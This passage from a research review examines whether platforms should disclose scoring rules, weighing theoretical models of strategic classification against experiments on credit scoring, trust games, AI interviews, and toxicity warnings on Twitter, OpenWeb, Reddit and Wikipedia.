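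The factor k comes from lost information. Shao and colleagues assume that people who know the current rule do not change their features when they can see that no change would get them accepted. If the decision-maker wrongly rejects one of them, it sees their real features and can learn from the mistake. People who have to guess the rule may make useless changes, and the decision-maker then cannot tell which of k profiles they started from. The same information is lost under a published rule if people make useless changes for some other reason, so secrecy causes the loss only by making such changes more likely.

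The result holds only when the decision-maker's algorithm doesn't use randomness and one of the candidate rules classifies everyone correctly once people respond to it. The count of mistakes is for the least favourable sequence of people. If there are only a few candidate rules, the decision-maker can limit its mistakes by accepting anyone whom at least one remaining candidate would accept. The result also depends on users knowing the old rules exactly, so it is stronger evidence against disclosing rules late than against never disclosing them. It applies most closely to a platform that publishes its ranking code and then lets the published copy go out of date.

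### Users who copy what works

Users can also learn to game a platform without knowing its current rule or any earlier one. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) models lenders and loan applicants who gradually adopt whichever strategies do better than average. Lenders can be moderate or strict. Applicants who would repay a loan can apply as they are or pay to look even better. Those who would not repay can fake their application or, at a higher cost, improve their finances.

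In the basic version, moderate lenders accept fakers and improvers alike, and strict lenders reject both. Faking gets the same result for less, so it spreads among the applicants who would not repay. Moderate lenders then lose money on them and strict lenders take over, which forces reliable applicants to pay to look better than they need to. When half of the applicants were reliable, the simulation ended this way from every starting point. Moderate lenders can survive only if

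share of reliable applicants > loss on a default / (loss on a default + gain on a repaid loan)

If the loss is 50 and the gain is 10, more than 83% of applicants have to be reliable. Even then, all the unreliable applicants fake.

Couto and colleagues simulated two remedies. In the first, moderate lenders could detect faking, and 96% of starting points led to moderate lenders, honest improvement, and no extra cost for reliable applicants. In the second, strict lenders told rejected applicants how to qualify and accepted those who really improved. Under the simulation's costs, when more than 8% of lenders are strict, unreliable applicants do better by improving than by faking. From an even starting mix, all unreliable applicants improved, but reliable applicants still paid to look better. Some other starting points led to cycles in which lenders relaxed, faking increased, and lenders became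 stricter again.

The model does not vary how much lenders disclose about their rules, so it can't be used to compare publishing the rules with hiding them. In the model, though, gaming can spread by imitation alone. The benefit of advising applicants depends on the strong assumption that strict lenders still catch every faker after giving the advice. Platforms that refuse to explain their decisions worry that they couldn't catch every faker if they explained them.

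Another result bears on platforms that change their rules often to stay ahead of users. When 85% of applicants were reliable and repaid loans brought a higher gain, 30% of starting points led to moderate lenders and universal faking. When lenders adapted five times as fast, 52% did. Couto and colleagues note that this does not entirely agree with a 2021 model by Tijana Zrnic and colleagues, in which a decision-maker who updated faster reduced the risk for both sides. It is too early to say whether frequent changes generally help or backfire.

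### When publishing a rule makes people work harder

So far, publishing the rule has helped only by correcting users' guesses. *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) found that it can also help when users could never have guessed the rule and all of them game it once they know it.

In the model, a firm hires at a fixed wage. Applicants have either high or low talent, and the firm wants to hire only the talented ones. It cannot see talent, so it uses two features. Education is a causal feature because it makes any employee more productive. Talented applicants can also get it more easily. The other feature is only correlated with talent. Wearing glasses, for instance, might be more common among talented applicants, but putting on a pair is very easy and does not make anyone better at the job.

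If the firm hides its rule, applicants know that education counts but not that glasses do. They decide whether to get an education, and the firm then hires on both features. If the firm publishes the rule, everyone puts on glasses. Glasses then no longer help the firm distinguish between applicants, and it has to rely on education alone. Platforms fear this loss of information, and Wang and colleagues assume that it is total.

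For example, suppose there are 100 applicants, half of them talented, and the job pays 100. A talented employee produces 150, an untalented one produces nothing, and education adds 40 to what either produces. At the start, 80% of talented applicants and 20% of the others wear glasses. The firm's profit under each policy depends on which applicants get an education, and that depends on what education costs them.

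| Who gets an education | Profit with a hidden rule | Profit with a published rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, under either policy | 1,000 | 0 |
| Only talented applicants, under either policy | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| Everybody, under either policy | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| Nobody if hidden, only talented applicants if published | 1,000 | 4,500 |
| Nobody if hidden, everybody if published | 1,000 | 1,500 |

The first three rows fit the usual objection to transparency. Publishing the rule does not change who gets an education, so the firm gains nothing. It also loses the information from the glasses, except in the second row, where it loses nothing because education already identifies the talented applicants.

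In the fourth row, suppose that education costs talented applicants 60 and the others 120. While the rule is hidden, glasses already give a talented applicant an 80% chance of getting the job. Education could raise that to at most 100%, adding no more than 20 in expected pay, so it isn't worth 60. Once the rule is public, glasses no longer distinguish talented applicants from the others, and the firm hires only people with an education. Talented applicants will now pay 60 for one, but the others still won't pay 120. The firm can therefore identify talented applicants perfectly instead of fairly well, and its staff are better educated.

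In the last row, education is cheap enough that everyone gets it once the firm publishes its rule. The firm still can't tell who is talented, so it hires everyone and benefits only from their education. With these numbers, the firm does better by publishing if education adds more than 35 to what an employee produces.

A more reliable hidden feature can strengthen the case for publishing it. When glasses predict talent better, talented applicants have less reason to get an education while the rule is secret. But the firm also stands to lose more information by publishing, so in cases like the last row, education has to add more before publishing benefits the firm.

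Applicants may be worse off even though they know more. In the fourth row, a talented applicant has an 80% chance of a wage of 100 under the hidden rule, for an expected pay of 80. Under the published rule, the same applicant is certain to get the job but keeps only 40 after paying for the education. An untalented applicant's expected pay falls from 20 to 0. Together the applicants lose 3,000, while the firm gains 3,500. Wang and colleagues found that in most cases where the firm prefers publication, applicants prefer secrecy, and vice versa. They report that both sides can gain if education has a moderate cost and talented applicants have only a slight advantage in getting it. The later journal version of *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* adds that the main findings hold under several extensions of the model.

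These findings suggest that a firm may want to publish its rule for its own benefit and at its users' expense, which reverses a common argument for transparency. They depend on the firm having a feature, like education, that people can raise only by becoming more productive. If applicants could buy false degrees, publishing the rule would make the glasses useless as a signal and leave the firm nothing reliable to replace them. Social platforms have few such features. Replies, followers and watch time can come from better posts, but authors can also solicit or buy them.

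### Four prerequisites for harmful gaming

Legal scholars have come to the question from the other direction, by asking what would have to be true for a disclosure to do harm. Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argue that people can game algorithmic decisions in far fewer situations than companies and officials claim. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, restate four prerequisites from that work. Unless all of them hold, a disclosure cannot seriously increase the threat of harmful gaming:

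1. The proxy is imperfect enough to leave room for gaming.
2. The disclosure is about characteristics that people can change enough to improve their chances.
3. Changing them is worth what it costs.
4. The change improves the proxy without making the person more deserving.

The first prerequisite for gaming is a scoring model that imperfectly measures what the platform cares about. Disclosing scores rather than rules doesn't change whether a model meets it. A feed that ranks posts by predicted replies does, because people also reply to engagement bait. Cofone and Strandburg point out that accurate proxies are generally hard to game, because they usually have a causal connection to what the decision-maker cares about. A company that says its model is too easy to game to disclose is therefore also admitting that the model measures the wrong thing to some extent.

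Score disclosure and rule disclosure differ most on the second prerequisite. People can't tell what to change from a single score or label, like the one on the cook's recipe. But scores become much more informative if people can get them on demand. An author who knew only that the threshold was between 60 and 100 could find it to within one point in six attempts, by testing a score in the middle of the remaining range each time. Letting people test drafts without limit may therefore reveal nearly as much as publishing the threshold.

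The second prerequisite for gaming is that the rule uses things people can control, such as hashtags, rather than things they can't, such as the age of an account. Users also can't change a platform's choice of training data or its model's objective, so the platform can disclose these without helping anyone game it. Cofone and Strandburg mention New York City's school admissions, which match students to schools using priority rules and random numbers. Officials have defended keeping the process secret partly by arguing that parents would game it. Parents might be able to game some of the priority rules, but they can't change the random numbers.

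Disclosure can make the third prerequisite easier or harder to meet. With a published rule, people don't have to work out the easiest way to raise their score. But the rule can also show them that gaming isn't worth the effort, for example when an author scoring below 60 learns that the threshold is 80. Showing people their scores has similar effects if they know the threshold, because they can see how far they are from it. Sometimes disclosure changes little because people already know what counts. Spammers, for example, presumably know that repeated links look suspicious. Cofone and Strandburg argue in an earlier working draft of *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Transparency* that if a feature is obviously relevant, only a very detailed account of how it counts could lead to more gaming.

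Under the fourth prerequisite, improvement, such as a borrower starting to pay on time, does not count as gaming. Cofone and Strandburg also exclude changes that correct a mistake. If the cook's recipe was never spam, removing the hashtags that confused the classifier makes the label more accurate, although the recipe is no better. The same edit by a real spammer would be gaming. A platform therefore cannot predict the effect of disclosing a rule without knowing who will use it.

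By these tests, telling people the label on one finished post should rarely cause much gaming, but publishing a detailed list of features that users can easily change often could. The tests require a platform to name the feature it is worried about, rather than object to gaming in general. They can't establish how much gaming would follow, or whether it would outweigh the benefits of disclosure.

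### Who decides what stays secret

A platform's own view of whether the prerequisites hold may be unreliable. Cofone and Strandburg describe this as a principal-agent problem, which arises when someone meant to act for another has different interests and is hard to supervise. They regard public bodies, and private companies in some contexts, as agents of the public. Secrecy can protect a good model from gaming, but it can also hide a biased or carelessly built one, and outsiders cannot tell which is happening. They cite an Amazon CV-screening model that systematically disadvantaged women.

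They conclude that companies and agencies should not decide alone what to disclose, and that disclosure may be worthwhile even when the risk of gaming is real. They would disclose error rates first, including how these differ between social groups. Error rates do not meet the second prerequisite, because they give users nothing to change. If the groups' error rates differed widely, the decision-maker would have to disclose more or justify keeping the rest secret.

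This argument is more convincing for school places or loans than for a social feed, whose owner could reply that it has promised the public nothing. A platform still has a conflict of interest if it can favour posts that earn it money and describe the secrecy as protection against spam. But the argument supports supervision more than telling users the rule. An auditor who examined the model in confidence could detect bias without helping anyone game it. Cofone and Strandburg accept this and propose giving different information to different audiences.

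### What secrecy can still achieve

Secrecy may be justified even if it only makes gaming slower and harder for the people who do the most harm. Cofone and Strandburg quote Joshua Kroll and colleagues, who argue that the process for choosing which tax returns to audit may need to be partly opaque. Honest taxpayers would have little use for the criteria, but tax cheats could use them to avoid an audit, often just by changing what they write on a form. The same reasoning applies to the spam-detection prompts that X withheld.

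Secrecy can even be better for honest users. In the threshold example, a hidden threshold of 60 leads to no errors if authors believe it is 55, and deserving authors spend nothing. A published threshold of 80 also leads to no errors, but deserving authors spend 2.50 on average to reach it. None of the theoretical results above rules this out. Ghalme and colleagues compare policies for a single fixed rule, and Shao and colleagues assume old rules are public.

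But this advantage lasts only while undeserving authors underestimate the score they need. Those who stop at 55 will notice that the platform is not recommending them and try a higher score. Authors who post most will learn fastest. A spammer with a thousand accounts can compare thousands of results in a day, while the cook may see one. In the Prosper experiment, applicants with more examples guessed the rule better, which suggests that secrecy could handicap occasional users more than professional spammers. A platform can look for accounts that run such tests or change the rule before spammers work it out, but frequent changes also leave honest users responding to old rules.

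Hiding a rule harms honest users more when they need to respond to it. Someone who writes recipes doesn't need to know how a platform detects a thousand accounts controlled by one person, so hiding the method does them little harm unless it flags them by mistake. But when a platform raises a threshold to compensate for gaming, deserving authors can reach it only if they know what it is.

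## Experiments that told people their score or the rule

The models above mostly assume that people respond sensibly to what they know or believe about a scoring rule. Researchers have tested this by telling people a rule or a score and watching what they do, usually comparing them with a group that knows less.

### A hidden and a disclosed rule in Kenya

The most direct evidence on rule disclosure comes from *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), which describes an experiment that paid 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi according to how they used their phones. The researchers installed an app that recorded over 1,000 features, such as how many calls people made and which apps they opened. The app imitated the digital lenders popular in Kenya, which turn such records into credit scores. Some borrowers have learned to game these lenders. In one press report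 the researchers cite, a fraudster used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's algorithm and took $30,000 in a day. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so their app based payments on a prediction of a personal trait, such as income or intelligence.

They began by measuring how hard each feature is to change. In control weeks, participants earned a flat reward whatever they did. In other weeks, the app offered each of them a randomly chosen payment for one behaviour, for example 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. Comparing the two showed how far a payment shifts each behaviour. The researchers assumed that each further change takes more effort than the last, which gives

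change in behaviour = payment per action / cost parameter

The parameter for sending a text is 0.035, so paying 1 cent per text should lead a typical person to send about 29 more texts a week. The parameter for making a call is 0.48, so paying 1 cent per call should lead to only two more calls. People find it harder to change their incoming calls than their outgoing ones, and harder to change how much their texting varies than how much they text. Gaming was twice as easy for someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability as for someone at the 10th.

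A standard prediction rule weights features by how well they predict a trait when nobody has a reason to change them. The researchers' alternative, first presented in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), follows the approach of Hardt and colleagues and picks the weights that leave the smallest error after people have responded to the rule, but it uses measurements of how hard features are to change instead of assumptions. Gaming does harm when some people do it more than others, because a skilled gamer can then look like a high earner. If it raised everyone's score equally, the rule could subtract the same amount from everybody. The adjusted rule therefore tends to rely less on features that are easy to change. To guess income, the standard rule deducted 0.40 cents for each text sent. The adjusted rule deducted only 0.11 cents, plus another 0.12 cents for each text sent or received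 in the evening.

In the final stage, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed, for example, that they were high earners. Some participants, chosen at random, saw only this offer. Others also saw the formula in plain words, with sliders that showed the payment for any number of calls and texts. When the formula was hidden, 61% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the wrong direction, such as sending more texts when the formula penalised texts. When people could see it, 75% of the changes went in the right direction, although only 17% were both in the right direction and statistically significant.

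For each rule, the table shows the typical gap between what people were paid and what they should have been paid given their actual traits, averaged over eight traits.

| Rule | Error when hidden | Error when disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Adjusted for gaming | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. Björkegren and colleagues report a 9% increase for the disclosed adjusted rule, but they measure it against the hidden standard rule. The disclosed adjusted rule had 11% more error than its own hidden version. These estimates are fairly imprecise. The 9% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, and a 2023 draft, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, gave 17% and 6% instead of 23% and 9%. For the income rule alone, disclosure raised the standard rule's error by only about 4%, which could easily be chance.

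Gaming did much less damage to the standard rule than the researchers' model predicted. From the measured costs, they expected the rule, once disclosed, to have an error of $7.78, over twice its error on data from control weeks, but the actual error was $4.64. The prediction for the adjusted rule, $4.02, was much closer. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) points out that responses varied widely even among participants who saw the rule. It warns that some theoretical results hold only if everyone responds perfectly. The earlier example, in which every author who games stops at 79, one point short of the threshold, has this weakness because real authors' scores would vary, and some would clear the threshold by accident.

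Sending fewer texts doesn't make anyone earn more, so participants who did it to change their score were only gaming the system. The experiment therefore can't show whether disclosure also encourages real improvement. It also tested secrecy under easy conditions, because each challenge lasted only a week and participants had little chance to try one guess after another, as a spammer would.

Most platforms will not pay thousands of people to reveal their costs, but they could ask for estimates. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, including academics and online workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to payments for different behaviours. The correlation between these guesses and the measured costs was only 0.30, but in a simulation reported in the 2026 online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, adjusting the income rule with the guesses gave about 80% of the improvement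 from using the measured costs. The guesses did not improve the rule for intelligence.

### Misjudging weights in plain view

Some of the scatter may come from people who see the rule but respond to it badly. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, tested this with 100 people in the United States. Each had to advise a relative on how to divide 10 hours between the parts of a college application, which an AI system would score. Some participants had two parts, a CV and a cover letter, and others also had an interview and a LinkedIn profile. A bar chart showed the true weights of the parts, which were either similar or very unequal. Each of the first four hours spent on a part raised its mark by 5 points, each of the next four by 2.5, and each further hour by 1.

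| Weights shown | Found the best plan | Put all 10 hours into one part | Other mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, similar | 21 | 0 | 6 |
| Four, similar | 14 | 1 | 10 |
| Two, unequal | 5 | 3 | 16 |
| Four, unequal | 1 | 1 | 22 |

With two unequal weights, the best plan was to spend 8 hours on the CV and 2 on the letter, but on average participants spent about 2 hours too few on the CV. With four weights, they spent 4 hours too few on the most important part, and 18 of the 24 participants spent time on the LinkedIn profile, when the best plan was to spend none. When the weights were similar, participants who missed the best plan spent too long on the CV, which had started with a lower mark.

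Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute the errors under unequal weights to a bias known from research on risky choices, where people underrate large probabilities and overrate small ones. If the CV counts for 75% of the score and the letter for 25%, the mildest bias that fits the answers would make the CV seem to count for about 64%. Someone who believed this would spend 6 hours on the CV and 4 on the letter, raising the total by 23.75 points. The best plan would raise it by 25, so the mistake loses only 5% of the possible gain.

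The same mistake matters more near a threshold, where someone who falls just short gets nothing. Ebrahimi and colleagues show mathematically that a firm can do worse with users who misjudge its weights than with perfectly rational users, even though rational users are better at gaming. This happens if most of the people who fall short by mistake deserve to pass. So some of the errors that Ghalme and colleagues attribute to secrecy could remain after a platform publishes its rule.

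The study has no group that had to guess the weights, so it can't show how much seeing them helped. Participants answered once, about an imaginary relative, and would probably have taken more care over their own application. The study also doesn't distinguish whether an hour spent on a CV would go into real improvement or padding.

### The number behind a grade

The clearest case of disclosure improving behaviour comes from a laboratory experiment in Munich. In *Social Scoring Systems for Behavioral Regulation*, Loefflad, Chen and Grossklags (2024) had groups of four, mostly university students, play repeated rounds of a trust game in pairs. Both players start with 10 units. The first player decides how many to send to the second, the experimenters double that amount, and the second player decides how many to send back. If the first player sends all 10, the second holds 30, and returning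 15 leaves them equal.

A scoring system deducted points from anyone who returned less than the equal split. A player who kept everything in the example above lost about 38 points out of 1,000. The score determined a grade from A to E, which senders could look up before deciding how much to send. Players in one arm knew their grade, their exact score and the range of scores for each grade, while those in a second arm knew only their grade. Both groups got hints about what counted as fair, but not the full formula for deductions. Players in a third arm had no scores and received reminders to be fair.

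| What players had | Players | Average share returned | Average amount sent (out of 10) | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade, score and ranges | 51 | 67% | 7.92 | 14.95 |
| Grade only | 50 | 59% | 6.41 | 13.42 |
| Reminders, no score | 47 | 52% | 6.41 | 13.14 |

Most players who saw their exact scores finished with an A, compared with 31% of those who saw only the grade. A likely reason is that players see a small deduction from a score immediately, while a grade may not change for several rounds. The score measured the conduct the system wanted, and players protected it by returning more, so their behaviour was improvement even if they acted only for the money.

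Disclosure also made players harsher. After controlling for other factors, Loefflad and colleagues found that senders who knew only grades gave 3.5 fewer units to a partner with a C than to a partner with an A. The gap was 6.7 units among senders who also knew the scores behind the grades, although they too saw only their partner's grade. The researchers suggest that people punish more confidently when they understand what a grade means.

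Players in a group influence each other, so each arm has only 12 to 14 independent observations, one per group. The reported significance levels, mostly below 0.001, probably overstate how certain the differences are.

### Scores that come true

Bauer and Gill (2023), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, studied what people do when they learn a score that they can no longer change, unlike the students in Munich, who could still protect theirs. Participants first answered questions about themselves, without knowing why. They then played the borrower in a game where an investor could lend them 10 units, which the experimenters tripled. Borrowers could return any part of the 30 units or keep it all. A machine-learning model used the earlier answers to predict whether each borrower would return more than 10 units, which would leave the investor better off.

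The experiment had five conditions. In the main one, borrowers learned the prediction and knew that the investor had seen it before deciding whether to lend. A baseline group played without any prediction. In the other conditions, the investor did not see the prediction, or human experts made it instead of a model.

Bauer and Gill asked each borrower for two decisions, one for each possible prediction, before revealing which prediction was real. Only the decision for the real prediction counted, so borrowers had a reason to take both seriously. The design shows how the same person responds to a correct score and to a wrong one. Comparing borrowers with good scores to borrowers with bad scores would be weak evidence of the score's effect, because a working model gives good scores to people who already tend to repay.

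Borrowers' repayments moved towards the prediction even when it was wrong. A borrower whom the model wrongly expected to keep the money tended to return less, which made the false prediction more accurate. Bauer and Gill call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, and their results fit two explanations. One is anchoring, in which people take the score as a starting point for judging what others expect of them. The other is that a bad score gives borrowers an excuse to be selfish, because they can decide that an investor who lends despite it can't care much about getting the money back. When investors had gone against the score, repayments moved towards it only if it came from an algorithm rather than an expert. Borrowers apparently saw different motives in ignoring an algorithm and ignoring an expert.

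The borrowers had nothing to gain from a better score, so this response is neither gaming nor improvement. But it can mislead a platform that checks its model against later behaviour, because a wrong score will look right if people change their behaviour to match it. Perdomo and colleagues call this performative prediction. A weakness of the design is that asking people to decide under both predictions may encourage them to give two different answers, so someone who learned only one score might respond less.

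Telling people they could view their credit scores had a better effect in a much larger field experiment. In *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (2021), Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman studied more than 400,000 people with student loans, some of whom received messages saying they could view their FICO score. They made fewer late payments than the rest, and their scores rose. Lenders want people to pay on time, so this was an improvement in behavior rather than gaming. A survey also found that people who received the messages were less likely to overestimate their scores.

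The two experiments differ in ways that could explain the opposite results. The student borrowers saw a real score that would keep affecting them and that they could raise by paying on time. Bauer and Gill's participants faced a single decision, after which the score no longer mattered. People who get a bad score may try harder if it can still change, and behave as badly as it predicts if it can't, but neither experiment tested this directly.

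### Job interviews assessed by AI

Few experiments measure gaming separately from honest effort. *From Opacity to Transparency* does so for job interviews, in eight studies that include two main experiments and a replication closer to real hiring. It measured deceptive impression management, which means misrepresenting oneself to make a good impression. Interviewees were more stressed and more deceptive when an AI system assessed them than when a person did. Making the AI assessment more transparent reduced both stress and deception to about the levels found with human assessors.

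This is the opposite of what platforms fear from disclosure. People who don't know what an assessor is looking for may exaggerate everything to be safe, and may see less need to once they know. But if the AI system had rewarded something easy to fake, such as particular keywords, telling interviewees might have led them to deceive more.

The second main experiment also studied the interviews' evaluators. Some judged alone, others saw the AI system's scores, and in a third condition the system decided by itself. Evaluators who saw the scores anchored on them and gave less weight to their own judgement, even though the scores did not distinguish honest interviewees from deceptive ones. Transparency therefore made interviewees behave more as they would with a human assessor, but it did less to correct the interview results.

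Platforms could run into the same problem when users appeal. If the cook disputes the spam label and the moderator sees that the classifier gave the recipe an 81% chance of being spam, the moderator may defer to the number. A platform could avoid this by having moderators judge the post before they see the score.

### Listeners who hide what they like

People also act strategically when an algorithm is only choosing what to show them. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player and gave listeners different information about how it chose songs, and different incentives to consider how their behaviour would affect later songs. They conclude that users commonly adapt their behaviour to shape future recommendations. In a survey after the experiment, nearly half the participants said they do this on real platforms. Some ignore things they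 like because they expect the algorithm to show them too much of the same.

These listeners change what the model measures without changing their tastes, but they do it to get better recommendations, which the platform also wants. Creators can lose out, however. If someone enjoys the cook's recipe but doesn't click "like" for fear of a feed full of recipes, a ranking model treats the post as not worth showing. Telling users more about how likes affect their feed could make this more common, and likes would then be a weaker measure of quality. The survey relied on self-reports, so it can't show how many likes platforms lose this way.

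### How far the results apply to creators

In these experiments, what a score measured mattered more than whether people knew about it. Disclosure made predictions less accurate in Nairobi, where texting was only a loose proxy for income, and improved conduct in Munich, where the score measured that conduct directly. A score on a social feed falls between the two, because both better posts and engagement bait attract replies. No experiment on published rules gave people both an easy way to fake a score and a harder way to earn it, and then measured how many chose each. The interview studies come closest, and transparency reduced deception in them.

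Creators may well be better at gaming than the people in these experiments, because they can keep trying new tactics and copying each other for years. The experiments also give every participant equal weight, while on a platform a few skilled accounts can produce a large share of the posts. A 23% loss of accuracy among ordinary phone users could therefore understate the damage from professional spammers.

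On the other hand, creators usually know less about how their scores are calculated and control less of what goes into them. Participants in Kenya had a calculator and a formula with at most three features, and they directly controlled most of what it counted. Authors can't tell from X's ranking weights how a change of wording would affect their score. Even with that kind of information, only one of the 24 Americans who saw four unequal weights found the best plan. Creators also compete for limited space in a feed, so a trick helps each of them less as others adopt it, whereas the earnings of participants in Kenya didn't depend on what the others did.

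In Munich, players penalised people with low grades more heavily when they understood the grades, so a label that only the author can see should do less harm than one that readers can see too. Bauer and Gill's results suggest that a mistaken label could also discourage an honest author. The cook might take less care over the next recipe after learning that X labelled the last one spam, especially if the label seems impossible to remove.

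## What writers do when a classifier flags their draft

Some services run a classifier on a draft when the writer presses "send", before anyone else can read it. If the score is above a threshold, the writer sees a warning and can change the text. A label revealed after posting comes too late to give the writer that chance. If X had warned the cook that the recipe looked like spam, the cook could have posted it anyway, rewritten it, given up, or kept the content and disguised whatever had triggered the warning.

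Platforms worry most that writers will disguise insults to get past the classifier instead of removing them. Disguised insults are hard to count, because both changes show up as revisions and both may lower the draft's score.

### Why retries help people who disguise their text

Writers learn little from a single warning, but if they can revise and resubmit the draft, they can work out which words triggered it. A visible score makes this faster because they can see when an edit lowers the score slightly, even if the draft is still flagged.

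Retries also make a pass weaker evidence that a comment is free of insults. Suppose 100 writers respond to a warning by removing an insult, and each revision has a 90% chance of passing. Another 100 keep the insult but disguise it, and each disguise has a 10% chance. With one retry each, 90 honest revisions and 10 disguised insults pass, so 10% of the comments that pass are insulting. With ten retries, nearly all the honest writers pass, but so do about 65 of those disguising insults (1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%), and 39% of the comments that pass are insulting. The classifier is as accurate as before on any one draft, but writers who keep the insult have more chances to get one past it. If they also learned from their failed attempts, the share would be higher still.

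Some services limit retries to deter gaming. Coral, which makes software for comment sections, allows one revision and sends the comment to a moderator if it still scores too high. OpenWeb, which runs comment sections for publishers, also allows one retry per comment.

### The Twitter and OpenWeb trials

The largest trial of these warnings, reported in *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021), ran on Twitter for six weeks in early 2021. It enrolled 219,052 people who had each drafted a reply in English that Twitter's classifier rated as offensive. A randomly chosen half saw a prompt that showed them the draft and let them edit it, delete it or post it unchanged, and the other half saw no prompt. The classifier was fairly reliable, and before the trial, annotators judged 95% of a sample of flagged replies to be toxic.

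OpenWeb had run a similar trial in 2020 with Jigsaw, a unit of Google whose Perspective model estimates how toxic a comment is. (Perspective will shut down on 31 December 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.) The trial covered about 50,000 users and 400,000 comments on sites including AOL, Newsweek and Sky Sports, according to the company's own account, Simon's *OpenWeb tests the impact of "nudges" in online discussions*.

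Both teams also read a sample of the revised comments and sorted the changes by hand. For OpenWeb, *To clean up comments let AI tell users* (2020), a repost of a WIRED article, reports that about half of the edits removed or reworded the offensive part and about a quarter were attempts to dodge the filter. The table applies these sample results to everyone who revised.

| What the writer did after a warning | Twitter | OpenWeb |
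|---|---|---|
| Posted the text unchanged | 69% | 36% |
| Submitted the comment afresh to test the filter | Not reported | 18% |
| Gave up | 9% | 12% |
| Removed or softened the offence | 8% | About 17% |
| Disguised the offence | 4% | About 9% |
| Revised in some other way | 10% | About 8% |

In both trials, about two people softened their comment for every one who disguised it. Twitter's ratio is uncertain because it comes from only 100 edits, 18 of them disguises. OpenWeb's sorting of edits also seems generous, since one of Simon's examples of a reshaped comment is a string of insults that became "Waters you're headed to hell!!"

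Far fewer people posted unchanged on OpenWeb than on Twitter, probably because OpenWeb could reject the comment or hold it for a moderator, whereas Twitter published the reply whatever the writer chose. OpenWeb's commenters therefore had more to gain from changing their text, and both honest revision and disguise were about twice as common there. The two sites also had different users and different messages, so this comparison is only suggestive. The 18% who submitted their comment afresh could get around OpenWeb's limit on retries because it applied to each comment, not each person.

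### Did the warnings reduce offence, or only the score?

People who saw Twitter's prompt sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies than the control group but about as many replies overall. However, Katsaros and colleagues counted offensive replies with the same classifier that triggered the prompts, so a disguised insult that scored below the threshold would not have been counted. The same problem affects the 96% drop in "very toxic" comments reported by The Southeast Missourian, a newspaper that gave commenters feedback from Perspective.

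Other evidence from the Twitter trial suggests the improvement was partly real. Annotators who read only the final versions of 1,113 edited replies judged 34% not to be toxic, although a few of those had probably been harmless before editing. People outside the experiment also responded slightly more politely to the group that saw prompts. Of their answers to that group's flagged replies, 2.9% were offensive, compared with 3.1% for the control group. These people had seen no prompt in the trial, so they had little reason to disguise anything.

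The prompt also affected what people wrote later. During the trial, 4.3% fewer people in the prompted group than in the control group drafted a second offensive reply, and 12.9% fewer drafted a fifth. The prompted group may have become more polite or learned what the classifier missed. People also got used to the prompt, cancelling 11% of replies the first time they saw it and fewer each time after that. People who often wrote offensive replies reacted to their first prompt much like everyone else, which suggests that many of them weren't determined to get around it.

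A live score can make the text worse. *RECAST* (Wright, Shaikh and colleagues, 2021) presents an editor that shows a toxicity score as the writer types, marks the words that contribute to it and suggests replacements. Fifty people edited four toxic comments in an ordinary text box and then four more in the new editor. The classifier rated 9.9% of the ordinary edits as toxic and 2.4% of those made with the live score. But when 1,458 other people compared the results, they tended to find the edits made with the live score more toxic.

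Without a score, participants had to imagine how another person would take the comment, but when they could see one, they could stop editing as soon as it was low. The score depended mainly on individual words. One participant found that an affectionate sentence containing a swear word scored 100%, while a politely worded hope that someone would not wake up tomorrow scored 2%. A current language model would probably score both correctly, but it would make other mistakes, and a live score would help writers find them. The experiment can't separate the effect of the score from that of the suggested words. Everyone also used the new editor second, when they may have been less careful, and they were editing other people's comments.

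### Telling writers which rule they broke

Reddit's Post Guidance checks a draft as the user types and shows a message, but no score, if the draft breaks a community's rules. The community's volunteer moderators write these rules, which are simple, for example that every title must end with a question mark. Some rules also block the post until the user fixes it. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 experiment with 97,616 users in 33 communities, in which half of the users saw the guidance.

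People with guidance submitted 13% fewer posts, but 5.8% more of their posts stayed up. They abandoned 42% of their drafts, compared with 37% in the control group. So the guidance discouraged some people from posting and helped others follow the rules. Their posts also received 29% more comments and 36% more upvotes. These responses are better evidence of quality than a falling score, because readers don't know whether a post's author saw a warning. The gain would probably be smaller if everyone had the guidance, since in the trial these posts were competing with posts written without it.

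Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found signs of disguised posts, though they did not count them. AutoModerator, Reddit's automatic filter, removed 35% fewer posts and comments by people with guidance, while human moderators removed about as many as before. Among people who submitted at least one post, moderators removed 17.7% more from those with guidance. The researchers suspect that some users learned from the guidance messages how to get past AutoModerator, whose rules are often similar, so moderators had to catch their posts instead. Alternatively, the guidance may have discouraged well-meaning people from posting, leaving a larger share of determined rule-breakers. The researchers accept that the comparison among people who posted may be biased, because it excludes everyone who gave up, so the two groups are no longer random samples.

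In a newer trial, Wikipedia tested Tone Check, which warns inexperienced editors when a model classifies the text they are adding as promotional. *ToneCheck.js*, Wikimedia's code for the feature, shows that editors can revise the text, ask for another check or dismiss the warning. Wikimedia's trial plan, *Run an A/B test to evaluate impact of Tone Check*, set no limit on how many warnings an editor could see, so editors had much more freedom than OpenWeb's commenters to search for wording that passes.

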